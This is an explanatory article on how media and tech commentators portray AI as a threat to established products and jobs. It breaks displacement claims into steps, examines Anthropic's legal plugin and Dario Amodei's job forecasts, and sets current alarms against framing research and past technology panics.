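# How the press and tech communities portray AI as a threat to established products and jobs, and why opinion swings between hype and scepticism

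## What is claimed when AI is said to threaten a product or a job

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material in response to instructions. It reached a mass audience in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT for free. Since then, journalists, investors, AI executives and online commentators have repeatedly said that it is about to destroy an established product or occupation, such as web search, copywriting, or software as a service (SaaS), meaning programs that customers rent by subscription over the web, often at a price per user. Others have just as often replied that this is hype. Writers on both sides call the danger "existential", by which they mean that it threatens the survival of a product, a firm or an occupation, although in other debates about AI the word can refer to the survival of humanity.

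A displacement claim is a statement that AI will destroy a named product, company or occupation, usually by some date. The incumbent is the established company or product that a newcomer might displace.

### The steps of a displacement claim

A displacement claim looks like one prediction but contains four:

1. Capability: AI can do a certain task well enough.
2. Switching: the people who now pay for that task will use AI for it instead.
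3. Dependence: the seller's revenue, or the worker's job, rests on that task.
4. Timing: all this will happen by a given date.

One part of the claim that AI threatens a product or a job can be wrong even if the rest is right. An AI system may draft good contracts, but law firms may be unwilling to use it. Customers may switch to AI for a task that never earned the seller much money. A job may include twenty other tasks, which is why economists distinguish exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, from job losses. Or the predictions may come true ten years late, which matters a lot to a shareholder or a student choosing a degree.

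Since the claim needs all four steps, it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Two people can therefore agree on what AI can do and still disagree about whether a company is finished. Similarly, a sceptic cannot conclude from a missed date that the steps about capability, switching and dependence are also wrong, because customers who stayed this year may leave next year.

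### A worked example: the legal plugin

On 30 January 2026 the AI company Anthropic released eleven open-source plugins for Claude Cowork, a program in which its AI model Claude carries out tasks on a user's files. Each plugin is a bundle of instructions and connections that adapts Claude to one kind of work. One was for lawyers, and Anthropic's launch text, *Customize Cowork with plugins*, described it in a single line: "Review documents, flag risks, and track compliance".

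Four days later, Legal Tech News published *Claude's New Legal Plugin Could Threaten Dominance of Legal Tech's AI Leaders* (2026). The leaders were Harvey and Legora, which sell AI products to law firms. That same day, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by more than 17 per cent as part of a wider fall in software shares, as Marchese reported in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (2026). In its strongest form, the claim behind such stories is that AI plugins will end legal software as a business.

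The first claim is about capability. According to *Legal*, Anthropic's catalogue page for the plugin, a user types a command and Claude compares a contract clause by clause with their company's "playbook", a file of its standard positions and acceptable limits. Claude then marks clauses green, yellow or red and suggests new wording. Another command sorts incoming non-disclosure agreements into those ready for standard approval, those a lawyer should look at and those that need a full review. Anthropic advises on the same page that licensed attorneys should review all outputs, so the plugin does a first pass rather than finished legal work.

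The best evidence on this step would be a blind test in which outside lawyers grade reviews of the same contracts by the plugin, human lawyers and existing products, and count the risks each one missed. Sellers' figures are weaker evidence. Microsoft launched comparable legal tools in October 2026 and reported that early users had kept roughly seven in ten of the suggested edits, but it published no result on an independent legal benchmark, as Ambrogi noted in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026). An acceptance rate also leaves out clauses where the software should have suggested an edit but did not.

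Damien Behan, innovation and technology director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that the plugin is "effectively a set of prompts" that would work with any large language model. If Behan is right, much of the capability existed before the headlines, and the incumbents can copy the plugin as easily as anyone else.

An AI tool can work and be on sale yet change little if few customers switch to it. Jenn McCarron, a former head of legal operations at Netflix, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* that other vendors already offered tools for sorting non-disclosure agreements, and that few of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, were using them.

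Later figures show that AI is widely used among lawyers, but not that anyone has left the incumbents. The International Legal Technology Association surveyed more than 500 law firms in 2026. According to Ambrogi's *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (2026), 76 per cent were using or exploring Microsoft 365 Copilot, 44 per cent Claude, 44 per cent CoCounsel, which is Thomson Reuters's own AI product, and 43 per cent Harvey. The shares overlap because many firms use several products. Half the firms had fully deployed Westlaw Advantage, another Thomson Reuters product, among their lawyers. Evidence that Claude is replacing the incumbents would require a count of firms that took it up and then cancelled or cut back a legal subscription.

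The AI companies have also made the choice between AI and existing legal software less stark than the headlines implied. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) announced connectors that link Claude to CoCounsel, Harvey and other specialist products. Within five months, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft released offerings that Ambrogi found to follow essentially the same model. A lawyer could do most of the day's work in Claude or Microsoft Word while the firm keeps paying for Westlaw. That would be far from the end of legal software, though Thomson Reuters might find it harder to raise prices if lawyers used Westlaw through another company's product.

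On dependence, Marchese distinguished between Thomson Reuters' large legal database and its tools for automating lawyers' routine work. The plugin competed mainly with the tools. Testing this step would require revenue figures split by task, but the company's quarterly report splits them by type of customer instead. Thomson Reuters (2026) reported that legal customers brought in $788 million of its $1,833 million revenue, or 43 per cent, in the third quarter of 2026, and that legal revenue had grown by 9 per cent in a year. Sales at the legal business of RELX, which owns the rival database LexisNexis, rose 10 per cent over the first nine months of 2026, and Koopman, in *Relx defies AI disruption fears as growth holds firm* (2026), linked the rise to law firms' growing use of AI-powered research tools. Both companies' legal sales therefore grew during the months when the plugin was supposed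 to be hurting them. Customers may be paying for something the plugin does not replace, or they may not have switched yet.

Time would separate those explanations, but the claim is vaguest about timing. "Could threaten" has no date attached, and a prediction with no date can never turn out false. Recurring revenue, presumably mostly from subscriptions, makes up 88 per cent of Thomson Reuters' total, so a customer's decision to leave may not appear in the accounts until a contract runs out. Koopman judged the longer-term threat still untested. A checkable version of the claim would give a figure and a year, for instance that Thomson Reuters will earn less from legal customers in 2028 than it did in 2026.

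### Five outcomes that headlines run together

The day after the share prices fell, eWEEK's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026) opened by saying that AI "is decimating many other industries", then listed falls in share prices. The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Claude’s Legal Plugin Poses AI Threat to Big Law’s Billable Hours* put a headline about what law firms charge above a sentence about the shares of two data companies. Both articles move from one kind of event to another. Claims that AI threatens a product or a job can refer to at least five kinds of event, each with its own measure.

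| Outcome | What would measure it | Why it need not bring the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI automates a task | Tests of quality; the share of real work that people hand over | Buyers may want the old product for other reasons |
| A product loses users | Cancellations and counts of active users | The company may sell the same customers something else |
| A company loses revenue | Its accounts, product by product | A recession, a price cut or the sale of a division has the same effect |
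| A share price falls | Market prices | Investors can change their minds before a single customer leaves |
| An occupation shrinks | Employment and wage statistics | Cheaper work can raise demand for it; jobs also vanish for reasons unrelated to AI |

Share prices move within hours and the other measures take months or years, so early stories rely on share prices. These are evidence of what investors expect, but they are easy to misread. Michael Kennedy, head of innovation at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that the sell-off was probably "more a bet against future growth than against survival". A standard valuation formula shows how much a lower growth forecast can reduce a price. Suppose a business will pay its owners £1 next year, investors want a return of 10 per cent, and they expect the payment to grow by 6 per cent a year for ever. The business is then worth 1 ÷ (0.10 −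 0.06), or £25. If investors lower the expected growth to 5 per cent, its value falls by a fifth, to £20, even though they still expect it to grow every year.

Company accounts can also mislead, because a fall in profit can be mistaken for an effect of AI. Operating profit at Thomson Reuters fell by 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while revenue rose by 10 per cent. The company attributed the fall in profit mainly to a one-off gain the year before, when it sold its remaining stake in another business.

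### Frames, hype and panics

Choosing which of these outcomes to lead a story with is an example of framing. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which framing means selecting certain parts of a matter and making them stand out in the text. That choice suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done about it. A report on the plugin that leads with the fall in shares and one that leads with the connectors to Westlaw can both be accurate yet leave readers with opposite impressions.

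Scholars call that an emphasis frame, because the two reports stress different facts. An equivalence frame presents the same fact in two ways. For example, a report could say that 94 per cent of the surveyed law firms use or are exploring generative AI, or that 6 per cent do neither. To find out how common a frame is, researchers use content analysis, coding many texts by fixed rules and counting the results.

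A framing effect is a change in people's beliefs or intentions caused by how an issue is presented. It is harder to establish than the frame itself. Graves-Sandriman cites studies in which readers' opinions of a technology often match the media's framing of it, but a match alone doesn't show which caused which, since people may choose outlets that already suit them. Researchers can test for an effect more cleanly by randomly assigning people to see different versions of a story and comparing their answers.

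Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence available when they are made. The claims may promise benefits or threaten harm, so "AI will cure every disease by 2030" and "AI will end legal work by 2030" can both be hype. Whether a claim comes true does not determine whether it was hype, since a wild guess can turn out right and a careful forecast can fail.

A technology panic is a wave of public alarm about a new technology, out of proportion to the harm it does. The idea descends from two older ones. One is moral panic, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen developed in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to clashes between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside towns. In a moral panic, people come to see a person, group or condition as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media exaggerate and simplify the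 threat, officials and experts offer remedies, and the alarm then fades or leads to new laws. Cohen held that people overstate how serious, typical or inevitable the harm is, though the underlying problem may be real.

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner coined the term "media panic" for the same kind of reaction to a new medium, such as computer games or the internet. The media start and spread the discussion, the tone is emotional, and people judge the medium either good or bad. The worry is usually about children and young people.

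Neither idea fits displacement claims exactly, since those claims concern incomes and profits more than morals or children. The test of whether alarm is in proportion to harm still applies, but it is hard to use because it requires some measure of the harm, and most of the evidence needed to judge a prediction about 2030 does not yet exist.

### Four views, and what divides them

People who study or argue about displacement claims mostly hold one of four views. Some think AI is improving so fast at paid work that many products and occupations built on that work will not survive. Others see another technology panic, in which alarm follows a familiar pattern and exceeds the damage. Critics of the industry say that people who gain from the threat exaggerate it, including AI companies, their investors and executives looking for a reason to cut staff. Others think the change is real but slow,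 because organisations need years to rearrange their work around AI, even when it can already do the job.

These views overlap more than their holders tend to admit. A person can believe both that AI companies oversell the threat and that the threat is real. Those who expect slow change often fully accept the claims about what AI will be able to do, and dispute only the timing. Where the views conflict, much depends on questions that evidence can address. Does the press exaggerate, or does it fairly report what its sources say? Why does opinion among people who work in technology swing so far between excitement and dismissal? What happened to the products and jobs already declared doomed? Do the stories change what readers expect and do? For example, a student might avoid a profession, or a customer might drop a supplier, because of a prediction that has not yet come true.

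## The case that the warnings are right

People who believe displacement claims argue that AI is getting better at paid work faster than most people expected. They also argue that harm to jobs and companies takes time to appear, so its absence today is weak evidence that it won't happen. The best-known advocate of this view is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the legal plugin.

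### Amodei's forecast

Amodei made his forecast in an interview that the American news site Axios published on 28 May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases him as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent "in the next one to five years". He expected losses in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions. Counted from the interview, the forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030.

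In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of AI. In an extract in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs, again within one to five years. The new forecast replaces "could" with the firmer "will", and "wipe out" with the vaguer "disrupt", since AI can disrupt a job without ending it.

By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful, according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He now said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that tenth expands to fill the working day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He was appealing to the Jevons paradox, in which using something more efficiently makes it so much cheaper that people use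 more of it in total. A worker who spends all day on the remaining tenth can produce ten times as much as before, so employment holds up only if customers want ten times as much. If they want three times as much, three workers in ten are enough.

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei was gloomier again. He saw "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", and suggested that this might be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. He added in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox. The passage on job loss gives neither a percentage nor a date. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and listed serious economic disruption among the risks.

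Anthropic's own economists are more cautious. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, Lichtenberg reported. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, released in September, models the American economy in 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of economic growth. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) described the most extreme scenario, in which nearly 14 per cent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. Roughly 7 per cent of workers or more would then be without a job because of AI. Adding that to the June 2026 unemployment rate of 4.2 per cent gives about 11 per cent. The lower end of Amodei's 2025 range is therefore close to the worst case that his company's economists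 modelled for 2030.

### Shumer's essay

In February 2026 Matt Shumer brought a similar warning to a mass audience with "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of about 5,000 words that he posted on X. Shumer is co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant. Fortune republished the essay on 11 February as *Something big is happening in AI* (2026).

Shumer compares AI today to the coronavirus in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked eccentric. About three weeks later, he writes, the whole world had changed. He thinks AI is at the same stage, when warnings still seem overblown. Much of his evidence comes from his own work, in which he tells an AI model what to build, walks away and comes back to a finished product. According to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*, he also wrote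 that AI had become able to create systems that improve themselves, and that one recent model had something that felt like "judgment". His advice was milder than the pandemic comparison, as he told CNBC that his core message was for people in work to start using and experimenting with AI.

Two days after he posted the essay, X showed 73 million views, though QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) warns that X's figures are not always reliable. Later reports put the total above 80 million. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read the 5,000-word essay.

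The comparison with an epidemic relies on the fact that something that keeps doubling can look small for years and then quickly become large. If AI took the jobs of one worker in a thousand this year, and the total doubled every year, it would reach 0.8 per cent of workers after three years and 6.4 per cent after six. For the first few years, the effect would be hard to distinguish in official statistics from the ordinary ups and downs of the economy.

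Critics mostly accepted Shumer's claims about AI's capabilities but rejected his conclusions. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and conclusions irresponsible. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* accepted some of his facts but disputed how far his conclusions went. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, attacked his comparison of AI to COVID, arguing that COVID spread without anyone's permission, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and rules on who is liable for mistakes.

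Pavón's objection seriously weakens Shumer's warning about speed. Nobody has shown that job losses from AI double on a regular schedule, and a virus, unlike AI, spreads without anyone having to buy it. Pavón also complained that Shumer's evidence was almost entirely personal. That evidence also comes from a favourable case, because someone who builds software can run the result to see whether it works, while a client who receives legal advice can't check it so quickly. Neither objection shows that Shumer was wrong about what AI can do.

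### From capability to lost jobs

Put together from its various holders, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI's capability has grown faster than expected.
2. AI now does whole tasks, where it used to do only parts of them.
3. Firms adopt it late, and then quickly.
4. Calm employment figures today are therefore weak evidence about the next few years.

The second step matters because employers may then need fewer people. An employer still needs someone all day if AI only drafts paragraphs that person must request, correct and assemble, but if AI can take an assignment and return finished work, the employer can ask whether one person could supervise what five used to do. When Axios interviewed Amodei in 2025, Anthropic's data showed people using AI mainly to help with their work, but he expected use to shift towards automation within a couple of years.

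Earlier machines also took over whole tasks, and people moved to other work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes Amodei's reply that he would "bet pretty strongly" against the same recovery this time. Amodei gives four reasons. AI is changing the economy faster than earlier technologies did. It covers most kinds of thinking at once, so a bookkeeper who retrains for another office job may find AI there too. It moves up from less skilled to more skilled work, which makes it harder to escape by getting better at the job. And its weaknesses may not last, because developers can train a model on whatever it does badly. eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* reports that he said at the New York Times DealBook Summit that he was concerned some people see AI as comparable to the internet.

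A standard objection to this from economists is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Amodei accepts the logic but doubts that it would protect anyone's living standard. If AI were thousands of times more productive than a person, the small costs of dealing with that person could exceed the value of the work. Even where work remained, wages might be very low, because comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any particular level of pay.

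On the third step, Axios described a change that comes "gradually and then suddenly", in which managers first stop creating new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the staff they have. A plausible reason for the suddenness is that firms in the same industry can buy the same AI models at similar prices. When a model becomes reliable enough for one firm, it is probably reliable enough for its rivals, and those that wait have higher costs. Amodei's answer to the objection that large companies move slowly, as Saanya Ojha summarised it in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, is that start-ups will help cautious firms to use AI and, where that fails, replace them. Entire organisations could then disappear before many individual jobs inside them do, which connects the claims about doomed products with those about doomed jobs. People who expect slow change mainly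 dispute whether firms really do speed up after a slow start.

Employment statistics are a lagging indicator. They move only after the change behind them is under way, so normal figures may be weak evidence against the warnings. Suppose a reader gives Amodei's 2025 forecast a 30 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that unemployment has an 80 per cent chance of still looking normal in 2026 if he is right about 2030, and a 95 per cent chance if he is wrong. By Bayes' rule, normal figures in 2026 lower the reader's estimate only to about 27 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.905). These numbers are invented, but they show why a low unemployment rate doesn't change the minds of Amodei's supporters.

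This defence no longer holds if unemployment is still normal in the middle of 2029. Assuming there was only a 20 per cent chance of that if Amodei's forecast is right, the same calculation lowers the estimate from 30 to about 8 per cent.

Some figures should also change before others. Lichtenberg pointed out that if employers were already replacing junior lawyers and analysts at the pace Amodei described, unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI should have begun to rise relative to the rest. McCrory found no such rise, though he found weaker hiring of young workers in those occupations. Weaker hiring is the first step in the Axios sequence, but it can have other causes.

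### Why warn before the harm

"The first step is warn," Amodei told Axios. A warning issued only after job losses appear in the unemployment figures would come too late for a government to rebuild its unemployment insurance or for a student to choose another degree. He acknowledged that critics accuse him of hype, and said they should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. Whether AI companies benefit from such warnings is a separate dispute.

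Preparing for an unlikely harm can make sense. If a measure costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, it is worth having whenever the chance of that damage is above 5 per cent. Anthropic applied this reasoning in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* conceded that the company could not confidently forecast how or how fast disruption from AI would come, and proposed policies for three cases, with unemployment at about 5 per cent, at 10 per cent and at an unprecedented level.

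But this argument shows only that a warning can be worth giving, not that it is true. A government can sensibly prepare for a 10 per cent chance of mass unemployment, but a student who gives up law because of the same warning has a 90 per cent chance of acting on something that never happens. The case for speaking early therefore supports warnings that include an estimate of how likely the outcome is, but not headlines announcing the end of a profession.

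### How the forecasts turned out

The best evidence for the first step is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about advanced AI, compared 18 months of results with forecasts by AI researchers, AI company leaders, the general public, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and himself.

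| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
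| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

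Todd's forecasts for both tests in the table were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

The most aggressive forecasters also expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI reaching superhuman ability within about three years. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked it against dated milestones in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. Yet even these forecasters underestimated how much AI companies would earn. They expected the largest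 to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The misses in Todd's list are less independent than they look, because progress in mathematics, programming and long tasks reflects the same general improvement in AI models. One mistake about the speed of that improvement would show up in every row. Todd thinks he made that mistake, because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster trend would last. Still, his list is strong evidence against anyone who dismissed the warnings because they expected AI to improve slowly.

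### How much this supports claims about jobs and products

Todd's evidence is mostly about capability, which is one of the four steps in a displacement claim. In the earlier example, where each step had an 80 per cent chance, certainty about capability would raise the probability of the whole claim only from 41 to 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Revenue is some evidence of switching, since customers do not spend $100 billion a year on a product they refuse to use. It does not show what they stopped buying, if anything, and Thomson Reuters' legal sales grew while Anthropic's sales did. The 5.7 per cent figure is also limited evidence. It was higher than most people forecast, but it counts tasks people did with AI's help, and by the same measure they did about 94 per cent of work tasks without it.

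AI has progressed much faster than forecasters expected, but Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effect on jobs by now. This is a problem for the warnings, because if greater capability quickly led to job losses, the faster progress should have caused more losses than expected. Believers can repeat the lag argument that the losses are still coming. But the link between capability and job losses may also be weaker than they suppose, and 18 months of results are not enough to show which explanation is right.

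AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tally of famous predictions, supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 it listed five settled forecasts. The one that came true was about capability, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four that failed were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would write 90 per cent of code. Five forecasts chosen for their fame prove little. Still, the forecast about code, which was Amodei's, fitted his own company even though it was wrong about the wider economy. By January 2026, according to Axios, AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's own products.

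Todd's results bear on jobs indirectly. They remove one reason some people had for expecting employment to be safe in 2030, which was that AI would still be weak by then. Those people would now need other grounds for the forecast, such as firms being slow to change or the demand for human contact.

### The movable date

Sceptics object that a warning can never be proved wrong if its date keeps moving. Amodei said one to five years in May 2025 and again in January 2026, then gave no date with his warning in June. On 25 November 2026, Puri (2026) reported his warning in the International Business Times UK under the headline *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. Five years from that headline is November 2031, eighteen months after the original deadline. Moving the deadline also undermines the calculation about calm figures, because the year in which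 they would be strong evidence against him never arrives.

Amodei attributes the wide range to the difference between how fast AI improves and how fast companies adopt it. He expects AI to be capable of most jobs well within five years, but he has met enough companies to know that some will take years to adopt it. A wide range is reasonable when the process is uncertain, and forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new. *AI 2027* shows that they can do so and still be held accountable, since its authors published dated milestones, graded their own predictions and reported that progress had been slower than they forecast.

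That reply works only if the old forecast stays on the record. Amodei's first version can be tested. If American unemployment stays below 10 per cent until June 2030, the outcome he warned of will not have happened on time, although a defender could point out that he said only that it "could" happen. The January version is harder to check until someone defines a disrupted job, and no single outcome can refute a "decent possibility". People who repeat the warning could make it testable well before 2030 by predicting earlier effects, such as how far hiring of new graduates in law and finance should fall by the end of 2027 compared with hiring in occupations that AI barely affects.

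## The case that this is one more technology panic

For at least two centuries, people have warned that machines would leave workers with nothing to do, but so far work has not run out. That record is the main evidence for the view that the alarm over AI is another technology panic. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the current version of this argument in July 2026. *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t*, his article for the R Street Institute, opens with headlines from 2015 and 2016, such as "A World Without Work". Pessimists Archive, an online collection of old alarms, traces them decade by decade back to the 1920s. *Don’t Panic* (Higgins, 2026) goes back further, to a time when most people worked on farms. Farming now needs far less labour, and mass unemployment did not follow.

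The argument goes beyond the fact that earlier alarms were wrong to explain why. The people who raised them could see which jobs a machine would take, but not the jobs that would come later, because nobody had invented them yet. If today's forecasters reason in the same way, they will make the same mistake. Thierer cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology finding that 63 per cent of American jobs in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argues in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that human wants have no fixed limit, so when machines take over one kind of work, people find another.

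The World Economic Forum's *Why we are still convinced robots will take our jobs* (2017) suggests that the fear keeps coming back because people tend to believe they live in special times. They believe this partly because they know little history and partly because they feel events more strongly when they live through them.

### Orben's cycle

The best-known academic account of the pattern comes from the psychologist Amy Orben. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, named it after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder up a hill for ever. It has four stages:

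1. Panic creation. A technology spreads quickly, and people connect it with a social problem that already worries them. They often assume that technology drives society and that society can do little to steer it, a belief known as technological determinism.
2. Political outsourcing. Politicians win attention by standing up to the technology, and leave scientists to find the solution.
3. Wheel reinvention. Scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with a crude question, such as whether the new device harms children. Only later do they ask which children, and which uses.
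4. No progress, then a new panic. The research comes too slowly to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives, and the public, politicians and scientists turn to that.

Radio prompted similar fears. Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

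Orben built the cycle to explain why psychologists keep repeating research on media and young people, and why that research so rarely helps policymakers in time. She was not writing about jobs, and the cycle doesn't show that the worries were false. In her account, people stopped worrying about radio because they moved on to something else, not because evidence reassured them. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* offers another reason why alarm fades. People with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young, so familiarity can calm people whether or not the technology is harmless.

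The cycle only partly fits alarms about work. In the cases Orben describes, adults mostly worry about children and believe they are immune themselves, whereas many journalists and programmers who write about AI fear for their own jobs. Governments also count jobs every month, which makes a false alarm about employment easier to detect than one about children's characters.

Thierer prefers the word "technopanic". In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), a paper mostly about fears of human extinction, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley define it as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. That definition includes justified alarm, and they accept that the label doesn't make a technology harmless. Showing that people are overreacting to AI requires comparing earlier predictions with what happened.

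### Two centuries of alarms about jobs

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. People associate them with the fear that machinery would impoverish workers, but that fear included no prediction of when this would happen. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, found that the rioters had several motives. Those in Nottingham cared more about low wages and working practices than about machines, while the wool-croppers of Yorkshire clearly wanted to slow mechanisation.

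The fear was wrong as a forecast for the whole country. The number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment generally stayed modest, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). Mokyr and his colleagues explain that the machines could do only a few of the things people do. The machines also created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later for telegraph operators and others in new industries.

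Pay took much longer to improve. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that real wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 per cent higher than in the 1780s. The Economist blames machines less than war and tariffs on imported grain, which made food expensive. Either way, someone who started work in 1790 could have spent a whole working life waiting for the benefits.

John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930 and expected that within a century people might work only fifteen hours a week. Lists of failed alarms often include him, though he was an optimist who described the unemployment of his day as growing pains. He was right that working hours would fall, but he overestimated how far. Annual hours per worker in the industrialised West fell by about half between 1870 and 1998, to 1,500, or an average of 29 a week. The unemployment of the 1930s came mainly from the Depression,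 and the American rate dropped from about 25 per cent in 1933 to under 2 per cent in 1944, even though industry kept using its machines.

The next big American alarm came in the early 1960s. In 1962 President Kennedy said, in remarks quoted by The Washington Times (2026), that the decade's major domestic challenge was to keep full employment while automation was "replacing men". Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964. The commission reported in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed persistent unemployment mainly on weak demand. It still expected some workers to suffer, and recommended public jobs and a minimum income for them. Unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, helped by tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War.

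Around 1980 people feared that the microchip would destroy jobs. James Callaghan, the British prime minister, asked a government think tank to study its effect on employment, and the trade unionists Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman warned in *The Collapse of Work* (1979) that Britain could lose millions of jobs within a generation. For several years they seemed right, as unemployment roughly doubled to about 12 per cent by 1984. Most economists blame that rise on recession, high interest rates and the decline of heavy industry. The number of people in work in Britain grew from about 25 million in 1979 to more than 27 million in 2000.

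Two later predictions had clear deadlines. Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) approvingly quoted a union leader who thought that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's workers could produce all the goods people wanted. In 2025, farming alone still employed roughly a quarter of the world's workers. In 2016 the AI expert Ethan Mollick bet the economist Rob Seamans that robots would take half of American warehouse jobs within ten years, leaving about 450,000. By Thierer's figures, the industry now employs about 1.8 million people, twice as many as when they made the bet.

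Mokyr and colleagues note that worries about technology have often appeared when economic growth was weak. In a recession, people easily blame machines for job losses that have another cause, and the alarm looks foolish once the economy recovers. Today's alarm is different because American unemployment was still low in mid-2026. That means the fear of AI can't be dismissed as a misreading of a slump, but also that people who hold it can't point to mass unemployment as evidence.

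### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

The most famous modern figure comes from two Oxford researchers. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47 per cent of American employment was at risk from computers. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, traced how they reached it:

1. At a workshop, machine-learning experts considered 70 occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each, given enough data. The answer was yes for 37.
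2. A statistical model learned to predict those answers from nine features of a job, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. The model then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. Frey and Osborne added up the workers in every occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more, which came to 47 per cent of the total.

Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 per cent describes what machines might be able to do over "a decade or two", or until about 2033. They wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. Other accounts dropped this distinction. *Oops* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes the study as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs.

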